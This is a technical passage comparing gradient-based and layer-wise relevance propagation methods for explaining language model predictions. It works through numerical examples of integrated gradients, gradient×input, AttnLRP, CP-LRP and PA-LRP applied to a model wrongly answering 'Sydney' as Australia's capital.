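Users of gradient methods also don't have to choose a propagation rule for each kind of layer, as they do with LRP. IG works on an unmodified network by repeatedly calling the gradient function that every deep learning library provides. Sundararajan and colleagues also show that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Other methods can also be reasonable. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3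 and a baseline of zero for both, IG gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

They also found IG useful for spotting faults. They trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for, and the scores mostly fell on sensible phrases, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. But the scores also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, presumably because of a coincidence in its training data.

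Bastings and Filippova use the strengths of such methods to argue against attention. People who present attention weights as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. They are usually developers, who need the explanation to be faithful more than to look convincing. These methods were designed for that purpose and follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes only one point in the middle. Attention is also hardly more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. And researchers often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, in which case they could use the gradients instead.

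This argument is convincing but limited. Bastings and Filippova include LRP and word removal among the alternatives and do not recommend any one of them. They show that gradients, unlike attention weights, target the right quantity, but a method that does so can still measure it badly. In the classifiers that Chrysostomou and Aletras tested, attention did better than both gradient×input and IG.

### Products and normalization

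Transformers contain two operations for which gradient×input gives the wrong total. The first is multiplication. In attention, the model multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the same hidden states. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with single numbers. The input $X$ is 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5. The query is then 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. If $X$ were 0, the product would be 0, so $X$ accounts for 180. But gradient×input gives

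$$3 \times (4\cdot 15 + 12\cdot 5) = 3 \times 120 = 360$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of $X$ through the query with the key held fixed, and the second is its effect through the key with the query held fixed. Each accounts for the full 180, so the method counts the same contribution twice. Edin and colleagues correct this in their method, GIM, by halving the gradient at such products. IG also gives the right answer here. The gradient, $40X$, grows steadily from 0 to 120 along the path, so its average is 60, and multiplying that by the input of 3 gives 180.

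Normalization has the opposite effect. A step that divides 3 and 4 by their joint length, 5, outputs 0.6 and 0.8. For the first output, gradient×input gives 0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second. The second score is negative because a larger second input would reduce the first output. The scores add up to zero even though the output is 0.6.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved a general version of this for LayerNorm, a common form of normalization that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

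$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{v + \epsilon}\,\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $R$ is the gradient×input score, $x$ and $y$ are the vectors before and after normalization, $v$ is the variance of the entries of $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total remains. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse. They also proved that attention heads generally change the total, so some heads count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

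Both problems follow from a theorem of Euler's. If multiplying all inputs by a number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, then the gradient×input scores add up to $k$ times the output. For a weighted sum, $k$ is 1, so the scores add up to the output. For the product of a query and a key, $k$ is 2, so they add up to twice the output. For normalization, $k$ is 0 because the output doesn't change when all the inputs grow in proportion, so the scores add up to zero.

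The residual stream carries each hidden state around the normalization that precedes a block, which limits that normalization's effect on the scores. But nothing bypasses the last normalization before the logits, and the scores for the entries of the hidden state there add up to almost zero, whether the logit difference is 1 or 10. The total over the input tokens has no fixed relation to the logit difference either.

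Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. The gradient describes the function correctly, since a larger second number does reduce the first output. Edin and colleagues point out that when part of the hidden state is removed, normalization amplifies the rest, and the gradient takes this compensation into account. That is appropriate for predicting the effect of a small change, but it hides part of the answer when someone wants to know which words supplied the evidence for "Sydney".

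### Vanishing and noisy gradients

Attention can compensate in a similar way. Imagine a longer prompt that mentions "Australia" twice, and a head that gives each mention a weight of 0.5 and a third word almost none. The value vectors of both mentions are the same. If one slightly lowers the match between the query and the first mention's key, the softmax moves the lost weight to the second mention, and the head's output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and derive it from the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to a match score $m_j$:

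$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial m_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The $a$'s are the attention weights, and $g_j$ is the effect on the output of raising $a_j$ alone. If all positions with a substantial weight have the same $g$, their terms cancel. The gradient is then almost zero, although lowering both matches together could change the output a lot. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience. Some credit still reaches both mentions through their value vectors, so they do not disappear from the explanation, but they lose the credit for drawing the head's attention. Removing the mentions one at a time can also miss this credit.

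Deep networks can also have very noisy gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues (2017) called this problem shattered gradients. In a deep network without residual connections, the gradients at two nearby inputs become less alike as layers are added, until they resemble random noise. Residual connections, which all transformers have, greatly reduce the effect but do not remove it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that saliency and gradient×input maps for Llama-3.2-1B looked very noisy. A map can look noisy and still be faithful, since the model could depend on many scattered words. But scores that change completely after a tiny change to the embeddings are a poor guide to what the model does with the prompt.

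### Compared with what?

IG avoids saturation and double counting only by introducing a baseline, and text has no obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture for images. For text they recommend all-zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, but they concede that this input does not correspond to any real text. Others use a neutral token such as a mask or a space. Zhang and colleagues note that for DNA one can shuffle the original sequence at random to get a baseline, but shuffled words may not make a sensible text.

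The choice of baseline can change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey consider an output that is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of 0 for both, IG gives each input a score of 0.5. If the baseline is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the scores are 0 and 1. Suppose the inputs stand for "capital" and "Australia". Both explanations are correct, but the first divides the effect of removing both words between them, while the second measures the effect of removing only "Australia".

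A baseline of zero embeddings causes a further difficulty in transformers. Normalization restores a shrunken vector to its standard size, so the first block receives nearly the same input along much of the path, until the embeddings are small enough for $\epsilon$ to affect the result. Much of the change in output can therefore occur near the baseline, where few of the sampled points lie.

Explaining an error also requires checking the logit difference at the baseline. Suppose it is 1.2 for the real prompt and 0.4 for the baseline, perhaps because "Sydney" is the more common word. The IG scores then add up to only 0.8. The remaining 0.4 is part of the error, but IG doesn't attribute it to any word in the prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, which would avoid this, but a natural baseline may not have a logit difference of zero.

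Arras and colleagues left IG and SmoothGrad out of their comparison partly because both have settings that can strongly affect the result and that a user cannot tune without already knowing the right explanation.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods can give no information about how a model behaves near a given input. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline (or its average output over the baselines, if there are several). A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, each feature gets the score it would have got from its own function alone. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both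 have these properties.

The proof relies on the fact that, with only one input, completeness fixes the score as the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, but leaves the rest of the function free to vary. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, one function could rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another climbs from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$ and then falls steadily to 1 at $x = 1$. IG gives both a score of 1, although a slight increase in $x$ would raise the first output and lower the second. The plain gradient at $x = 1$ is 1 for the first function and −2 for the second.

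Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always construct such pairs, provided that the baseline lies outside the region of interest and the class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions. Neural networks easily satisfy the second condition. If a user decides from the scores whether the output rises or falls with an input, the probability of being right when it rises and the probability of being right when it falls add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin toss. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output depends on the input at all within the region. Even for a very simple family of curves, the sign of a complete and linear score contradicted the slope at least a quarter of the time.

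The theorem does not cover plain gradients or SmoothGrad. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. The theorem also does not cover gradient×input, because that method is not complete, as the total of 360 shows.

The result from Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover LRP either. They do not discuss it, and they treat an attribution method as depending only on the function a model computes, a baseline and an input. LRP has no baseline input, and its scores depend on how the network is built. This is not evidence that LRP is reliable, since a method can fail even if no theorem proves that it must. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is much broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

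A worst-case theorem also does not show how well the methods work on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small networks, none of them language models, on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

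The theorem has limited relevance to language model errors because it concerns changes in a region that does not include the baseline. A developer who wonders about "capital" usually wants to know what would happen without it. If removing the word means replacing it with its baseline embedding, the theorem's first condition no longer holds. IG can still misstate the effect of removing a word when words interact. In the product example with both baselines at 0, each input scores 0.5, but removing either one would lower the output by 1.

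### Sensitivity and responsibility

Gradients can at least address why a model preferred "Sydney" to "Canberra". The gradient of the logit difference is the gradient for "Sydney" minus the gradient for "Canberra", so gradient×input and IG both give signed contrastive scores, which raw attention cannot do. Saliency loses the sign because it uses only the length of the gradient. Subtracting one saliency map from another does not help, because subtracting the lengths of two gradients does not generally give the length of their difference.

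But a gradient describes the model at the point where it has already made the mistake. Suppose "Australia" has pushed the logit difference from 0 up to 3, where it has levelled off, while "capital" has lowered it slightly and would lower it further if its embedding changed a little. Saliency then ranks "capital" first and gives "Australia" almost nothing, even though "Australia" is responsible for the error. The ranking correctly shows where a small change would help most, but nobody can make such a change by editing the prompt, because no other word has an embedding that close to the one for "capital".

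A score near zero is just as ambiguous. When Qwen3-0.6B put a comma in a travel plan that was supposed to have none, a low saliency for "commas" could have meant either that the word had no effect on the output or that its effect had already levelled off. IG can sometimes distinguish these cases, because a word whose effect has levelled off still changes the output early in the path, while a word with no effect never does. But positive and negative gradients along the path can cancel, so even an IG score of zero does not prove that the word had no effect.

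Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing it by running the model on altered inputs, which can take many runs. In one of their examples, checking whether ten inputs affect the output takes about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90 per cent of real effects. For a short prompt, leave-one-out takes far fewer. "The capital of Australia is" needs only five extra runs.

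## Propagating relevance layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit difference among the input tokens, whereas a gradient describes how the difference would change if the input changed. LRP starts at the output with the logit difference, say 2 between "Sydney" and "Canberra", and splits it among the neurons that feed directly into it. It then splits each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons one layer further down, and repeats this until every input token has a share.

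Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They worked on image classifiers, where a pixel with positive relevance is evidence that the object is in the picture and one with negative relevance is evidence against. In a language model, when the starting score is a logit difference, positive relevance means that a token pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

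### Dividing a neuron's relevance

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by two constraints, not by a fixed formula. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the amounts it receives from the layer above, and it must pass the same total down to its own inputs. The total therefore stays the same in every layer, a property known as conservation:

$$y = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(0)}$$

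Here $y$ is the output score and $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, with the embeddings as layer 0.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs with values 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2. It adds their contributions, 6 and −2, and outputs 4. Suppose also that it has received a relevance of 2 from the layer above. Conservation requires only that the two inputs' shares add up to 2, so they could be 1.5 and 0.5, or 100 and −98. Bach and colleagues admit that conservation alone neither fixes a unique answer nor guarantees a meaningful one. Their counterexample is a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Here it gives 1.5 and 0.5, so the second input gets positive relevance although it lowered the neuron's output.

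They therefore made each input's share proportional to its signed contribution. The first input gets 6/4 of the relevance, or 3, and the second gets −2/4, or −1. If the neuron pushed towards "Canberra" and so had a relevance of −2, the shares would be −3 and 1. The second input's relevance would then be positive because it lowers the activation of a neuron that pushes towards "Canberra".

Many layers also add a constant, the bias. With a bias of 1, the neuron in the example outputs 5, and the inputs get relevance scores of 2.4 and −0.8. The remaining 0.4 goes to the bias and is not propagated further, because the bias is not part of the prompt. The tokens' scores then don't add up to the output unless one counts the bias as an extra input.

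The division causes trouble when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 6 and −5.99, the neuron would output 0.01, and a relevance of 2 would turn into shares of 1,200 and −1,198. Bach and colleagues limit this by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator. The result is the ε-rule for linear layers:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_i\,w_{ij} + b_j$$

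The sum runs over all neurons $j$ that input $i$ feeds into, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias of $j$. The stabilizer also absorbs relevance. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the shares in the last example shrink to 600 and −599, which add up to 1 instead of 2.

### From the logits back to the embeddings

Some transformer operations do not fit this rule, mainly normalization, the softmax, and multiplications in which both factors depend on the prompt. Two sets of rules for these operations are in common use. CP-LRP (conservative propagation) goes back to Ali and colleagues, and AttnLRP comes from the 2024 paper *AttnLRP* by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues. They differ only in how they handle the multiplications and the softmax.

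The last step of the forward pass is linear. The model multiplies each entry of the final hidden state by the matching entry of a token's output vector and adds up the products to get the logit. To explain the Sydney error, we subtract the output vector of "Canberra" from that of "Sydney". The relevance of each entry of the hidden state is its product with the matching entry of this difference. Every rule then multiplies the incoming relevance by amounts that depend only on the forward pass. A single backward pass therefore explains the logit difference, and the result equals the explanation of "Sydney" minus the explanation of "Canberra".

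Relevance next passes through the final normalization, where the total of the gradient×input scores drops to near zero. Ali and colleagues prevent this by treating the divisor as a constant. The earlier example divides 3 and 4 by their joint length of 5. With the divisor held constant, this step multiplies each input by 0.2, and the first input receives the whole first output of 0.6. Some kinds of normalization also subtract the mean, which is a linear operation and falls under the ε-rule. Achtibat and colleagues use the same treatment and show that it follows from approximating the normalization around an input of zero instead of around the actual input.

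Because LRP treats the factor as a constant, it doesn't account for how a larger second input reduces the first output. If a word affects the answer mainly by enlarging the hidden state, so that everything else in it shrinks, the word receives no relevance for that effect.

The ε-rule applies when a block's output is added to the residual stream. If an entry of the hidden state was 3 and the block added 1, three quarters of the entry's relevance stays in the stream and one quarter goes into the block.

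Inside the feed-forward block, the ε-rule applies to the two matrices. The non-linear function between them has one input and one output per neuron, so the input receives all the relevance of the output. This identity rule handles one kind of saturation. For example, tanh levels off near 1. At an input of 3, its output is 0.995 but its slope is only about 0.01, so gradient×input gives the input a score of 0.03, while LRP gives it 0.995. However, LRP fails on the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which Sundararajan and colleagues used to illustrate saturation. At $x=2$ the ReLU outputs zero, so the entire output of 1 comes from a bias, which receives all the relevance.

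The Llama models have a more complicated feed-forward block, which multiplies the output of the non-linear function by a second linear function of the same hidden state. Both factors depend on the prompt, and AttnLRP divides the relevance of their product equally between them. Achtibat and colleagues call this the uniform rule. They treat the factors equally because the product would be zero if either one were zero. The Shapley value with a baseline of zero also gives each factor half.

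The uniform rule also prevents the double counting in gradient×input. In the earlier example with a product of 180, it gives the query and the key 90 each, as GIM does.

Ali and colleagues did not discuss this kind of feed-forward block. Achtibat and colleagues extended their reasoning to it so that they had a version of CP-LRP to compare with. They treated the output of the non-linear function as a constant and sent all relevance through the other factor. Arras and colleagues report that early implementations, including Ali and colleagues' own, applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward activations. The results from 2022 therefore come from a slightly different method than later results for CP-LRP.

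### Two ways through an attention head

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants. A head is then a linear layer, and the ε-rule sends all the relevance to the values:

$$R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

As before, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $v_j$ is the value vector and $o_i$ is the head's output. The index $p$ runs over the entries of $v_j$ and $o_i$. Queries and keys receive no relevance, so a word gets credit for the content it supplied but not for drawing the head's attention to itself or to another word.

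AttnLRP applies the uniform rule. The values get half of what CP-LRP would give them, and the attention weights get the other half:

$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

From the weights, relevance has to pass back through the softmax to the match scores $m_{ij}$ between queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax by a straight line at the actual input and obtain

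$$R(m_{ij}) = m_{ij}\Big(R(a_{ij}) - a_{ij}\sum_k R(a_{ik})\Big)$$

The uniform rule then splits each match score's relevance between the query and the key, and the ε-rule passes it back to the hidden states from which the model computed them.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a head at "is" looks only at "capital" and "Australia", with match scores of 0 and 1.1. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.25 and 0.75. Let the values be single numbers, −2 for "capital" and 2 for "Australia". The head outputs −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and we assume that its relevance is also 1. The two variants divide it as follows:

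| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| value of "capital" | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| value of "Australia" | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| key of "Australia" | 0 | 0.21 |
| query at "is" | 0 | 0.21 |
| bias of the softmax | 0 | 0.09 |

AttnLRP differs from the other methods in assigning relevance to the query, which receives 0.21 here. In an earlier layer, the position of "is" may have picked up information from "capital" that made the query match "Australia" well. If so, AttnLRP can pass part of the 0.21 down to "capital", which CP-LRP, attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention rollout cannot do.

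The last row of the table shows the relevance that AttnLRP does not give to any word. A softmax over $N$ equal scores outputs $1/N$ for each, even if all the scores are zero. Achtibat and colleagues regard this output as a hidden bias that absorbs any relevance the straight-line approximation does not assign to the match scores. They count this relevance as preserved because they treat biases as neurons, but it is missing from the scores of the words.

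The amount of relevance lost to the bias can be large, because AttnLRP has the same self-repair problem as ordinary gradients. When a head divides its weight equally between two mentions of "Australia", the softmax rule subtracts all the relevance each weight received, so both match scores get zero. Half of the head's relevance is then lost to the bias. Nearly the same happens when a head puts almost all its weight on one token, because the softmax has levelled off. In both cases, the other half still reaches the words through their values.

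The bias can also receive negative relevance, which increases the total for the words. If the values in the example were −10 and 4 instead of −2 and 2, the head would output 0.5. With a relevance of 0.5, the head would pass 0.25 to the attention weights, but the match scores would receive about 1.44 in total. AttnLRP therefore conserves relevance strictly in the matrix multiplications and the normalization, but not in the softmax.

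Earlier versions of LRP for transformers forced conservation on the softmax, either by spreading the bias evenly over the match scores or by applying the identity rule. Both methods can give relevance to a match score that is zero. The next step then divides by that zero, or by the tiny $\varepsilon$ that replaces it. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a question about how high the 1922 Everest expedition climbed, which Llama-2-7B answered correctly. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the words' scores lay between −4 and 4. With either of the older rules, they ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, and the map looked like random noise.

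CP-LRP avoids the problem by not propagating relevance through the softmax. Later experiments give conflicting results on whether the extra path in AttnLRP improves explanations.

### A gradient with a changed backward pass

These rules look quite unlike differentiation, but Arras and colleagues proved that both variants are gradient×input with a few changes to the backward pass. The idea of the proof is to follow the relevance per unit of activation, $c_j = R_j / z_j$, instead of the relevance itself. For a linear layer and an $\varepsilon$ of zero, the ε-rule becomes

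$$R_i = z_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j$$

The second equation is the chain rule. If $c_j$ were the gradient of the output with respect to neuron $j$, then $c_i$ would be the gradient with respect to neuron $i$. LRP and gradient×input are therefore equivalent on linear layers.

For an activation function $g$, the identity rule requires $c_i z_i = c_j\,g(z_i)$, so $c_i = c_j\,g(z_i)/z_i$. An ordinary backward pass multiplies $c_j$ by the slope $g'(z_i)$. LRP instead multiplies it by the ratio of output to input, which is the average slope between zero and $z_i$. For the ReLU, the slope and the ratio are equal whenever the neuron is active. For tanh at $z_i = 3$, the slope is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.33.

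The other rules translate in the same way:

| Operation | Ordinary gradient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear layer | chain rule | chain rule | chain rule |
| activation $g(z)$ | slope $g'(z)$ | ratio $g(z)/z$ | ratio $g(z)/z$ |
| normalization | includes the effect on the divisor | divisor constant | divisor constant |
| attention weight × value | full gradient to both | value only | half to each |
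| softmax | slope | nothing arrives | slope |
| query × key | full gradient to both | nothing arrives | half to each |

AttnLRP's softmax rule is plain gradient×input, so it shares the gradient's weakness when several words carry the same information.

A programmer can make these changes without writing any LRP rules. Deep learning software has a command that marks a number as constant, so the backward pass does not go through it. Ali and colleagues apply it to the attention weights and the divisor, then run ordinary gradient×input. For the uniform rule, Arras and colleagues replace a product $ab$ with $\tfrac12 ab$ plus a second $\tfrac12 ab$ marked as constant. The model's output stays the same, but the gradient halves. This form contains no division, so it needs no $\varepsilon$.

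The proof shows that LRP and gradient methods both multiply each embedding by something that a backward pass computes, so the dispute between them is about which backward rules to use at the activations, the normalization and the products. An ordinary gradient has a clear meaning at each of these places, which is the effect of a tiny change. The LRP rules instead determine roughly how much of the present output to credit to each input, and the result depends on conventions such as the equal split.

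The changes also explain why LRP lacks implementation invariance. The function $\tanh(x)$ is identical to $2\sigma(2x) - 1$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = 1$ both equal 0.76. The identity rule gives $x$ a relevance of 0.76 if a network computes the first form. In a network that computes the second, the sigmoid term contributes 1.76 and a bias contributes −1, so $x$ gets 1.76. An ordinary gradient is the same for both. Even if one accepts that the two networks can get different explanations, it is hard to justify giving the word more than twice as much relevance in the second.

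LRP takes one forward pass and one backward pass, the same as gradient×input, however long the prompt is. Ali and colleagues note that CP-LRP often needs slightly less computation, since the backward pass skips part of the network. When Arras and colleagues computed AttnLRP in the gradient form, it ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as in the original software, which applied each rule explicitly. Like any backward pass, LRP has to keep the results of the forward pass in memory. If memory is short, the software can store some of them and recompute the rest, which takes a second forward pass but makes the memory needed grow only with the square root of the number of layers. Leave-one-out needs less memory but far more runs of the model on a long prompt.

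### The case for relevance propagation

Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek were among the researchers who introduced LRP in 2015. Montavon later worked on CP-LRP, and Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin worked on AttnLRP and on the comparison by Arras and colleagues. They mainly argue that LRP explains the score, whereas a gradient does not. Bach and colleagues point out that a function's value at a point is not directly related to its slope there. A logit difference of 5 can occur with a steep gradient or a zero gradient. The gradient may also point towards a nearby peak where the model would give the same answer more confidently. A user who asks why the model preferred "Sydney" wants to know what separates the present score from a neutral one, and the direction of that peak does little to explain this.

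*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) argues that a feature should count as relevant to an image classifier only if the classifier reacts to it and the feature is present in the picture. Saliency uses only the first condition.

These arguments are strong against saliency but weaker against other gradient methods. Gradient×input also takes into account whether a feature is present. Integrated gradients also divides up the output, relative to a baseline, and its completeness property fixes the sum of the words' scores. AttnLRP has no such guarantee. LRP's advantages over integrated gradients are that it needs one backward pass instead of 20 or more, and that the user doesn't have to choose a baseline. LRP's rules still have a built-in reference point of zero, although Bach and colleagues stress that the method needs no second input for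 comparison. The identity rule uses the average slope from zero, the normalization rule comes from an approximation at zero, and the uniform rule is the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. Unlike a baseline of zero embeddings, this reference point applies separately at each operation, and the model never has to process an empty prompt.

Achtibat and colleagues also stress that LRP, unlike gradient-weighted rollout, keeps the sign of each contribution. In the attention head example, both variants of LRP give the value of "capital" a negative score.

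Third, LRP produces a relevance for every neuron it passes through, without extra computation. Achtibat and colleagues used this on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, which completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". AttnLRP gave a high relevance to neuron 3948 in the feed-forward block of layer 17. The texts that activated this neuron most strongly were about cold weather, and the neuron raised the logits of words such as "freezing". The researchers then switched off neuron 3948 and strongly amplified another neuron, which AttnLRP had found relevant for the word "sweets" in a sentence about children and sugar. After these changes, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

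This is attractive to a developer, because scores on the prompt cannot show what the model did with a word. If "Australia" has a high relevance for "Sydney", one could look for the neurons through which that relevance passed. The ice bear experiment shows that AttnLRP can find neurons that affect the output, but not that it finds them better than gradient×input, which also scores every neuron in one backward pass. The experiment also examined a correct prediction rather than an error. Attention weights and word removal do not reach individual neurons with so little computation. CP-LRP reaches all neurons except those in the queries and keys.

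Users still have to choose rules. In image models, the ε-rule gives noisy maps, and Achtibat and colleagues replace it in many layers with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions that agree with the neuron's output. They tried combinations of settings and kept those that did best in deletion tests. They saw no such noise in language models and used the ε-rule throughout, so there are no settings to tune.

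LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, is licensed for free use only for personal and scientific purposes because LRP is patented. The library also comes with a warning that attributions for Qwen3 are skewed towards the first token, and a recommendation to use contrastive explanations for GPT-2. The warning matters here because Tan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to errors made by Qwen3 models.

### Relevance for positions

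*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) objects that LRP for transformers explains only half of the input, because it leaves out word order. A transformer needs information about order because attention on its own treats the words as an unordered set. Some models add a position vector to each embedding. Llama and most other recent models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that the match between them depends on how far apart they are. LRP treats these rotations as constants and gives them no relevance.

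For models with position vectors, Bakish and colleagues prove that relevance is lost if one counts only the word embeddings' share. They measured the position vectors' share of the total relevance in three sizes of an image transformer and found 17, 22 and 9 per cent. The loss follows directly from the ε-rule for additions and is a problem only if one discards the position vectors' share. When Ali and colleagues checked conservation, they counted the sum of embedding and position vector as the input, which includes all the relevance but doesn't separate the two shares.

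When positional encodings are inside the attention blocks, the queries and keys receive the relevance that the positions do not, so the total is not the problem. Bakish and colleagues give the example of a tiny model with two tokens, in which the queries and keys are always zero, the values are constant, and only a term for the distance between the tokens affects the attention weights. LRP gives both tokens a score of zero, which they call unfaithful. But replacing either word would not change the output, so zero is correct as a measure of how much the words mattered. The objection is convincing only if the explanation is also meant to cover word order.

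Their method, PA-LRP, treats each token as a pair of a word and a position, with a separate place in every layer to collect the position's relevance. For position vectors, it divides the relevance between word and position with the ε-rule. For rotary encoding, it applies the uniform rule to the product of rotation and query, and does the same for the key:

$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i)$$

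Here $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ are the rotated query and key at position $i$. All other rules are the same as in AttnLRP. A token's final score is the sum of its positive word relevance and its positive position relevance from all layers.

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP and with a version that uses only position relevance. The table shows their results when they restored tokens in order of relevance. Higher numbers are better.

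| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3-8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3-8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

PA-LRP is ahead in every row, but its gain is very small for next-word prediction, the task closest to explaining an error. A second measure, the squared change in the model's output, fell by about 3 per cent on that task and by 15 per cent on film reviews with Llama-2-7B. On TinyLlama, PA-LRP did slightly worse than AttnLRP in one of the two tests of this kind, at 4.08 against 4.03. For image models, PA-LRP was better at identifying unimportant regions, but it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons when the researchers removed the most relevant regions first.

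Surprisingly, positions alone do almost as well as AttnLRP. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that position relevance carries much of the signal, but the rule for rotary encoding may explain it instead. The rule gives the rotation half of whatever relevance reaches the rotated query and key, whether or not the position made any difference. A large score may therefore only mean that the query or key at that position mattered, perhaps because of its content. In higher layers, the vector at a position also contains information from other words, yet PA-LRP credits the relevance it collects there to the token at that position, a weakness it shares with raw attention.

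The way PA-LRP adds up relevance also seems to contribute to the result. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting positive relevance separately in each layer, the score for Llama-2-7B on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

Word order could well matter for some errors. When Qwen3-0.6B copied "First" from the prompt instead of opening a bracket, it probably relied on position, since copying depends on knowing which word comes next. PA-LRP might show this where AttnLRP does not. But PA-LRP keeps only positive contributions, so it would not show that "brackets" had counted against "First". One could keep the negative contributions too, but Bakish and colleagues' results do not cover that version.

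## One wrong answer explained by every method

The methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same mistake. Suppose the prompt is "Australia's capital city is" and the model answers "Sydney". The example below reduces the model to a single attention head with invented numbers. The output $y$ is the logit for "Sydney" minus the logit for "Canberra".

Each word's embedding has two coordinates. The head uses the first as the word's value and the second as its key. The last position, "is", supplies a query of 1, so a word's match score equals its key. The last position itself gets no attention.

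| Word | Value $v_j$ | Key $k_j$ | $e^{k_j}$ | Weight $a_j$ | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | ln 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| capital | −1 | ln 3 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| city | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The last column adds up to 0.7, so "Sydney" is about twice as probable as "Canberra". "Australia" gets most of the attention and mildly favours "Sydney". "City" favours "Sydney" strongly but gets little attention, and "capital" favours "Canberra".

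### Computing the scores

Attention needs no calculation, since its scores are the weights. The gradient methods need two derivatives for each word:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_j} = a_j, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial k_j} = a_j\,(v_j - y)$$

The second of the two derivatives measures how the output changes when a word receives slightly more attention. The extra weight comes from the other words, so the output rises only if the word's value is above the current average of 0.7. This derivative is 0.18 for "Australia", −0.51 for "capital" and 0.33 for "city". Saliency is the length of the vector formed by the two derivatives, which for "capital" is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.51^2} = 0.59$.

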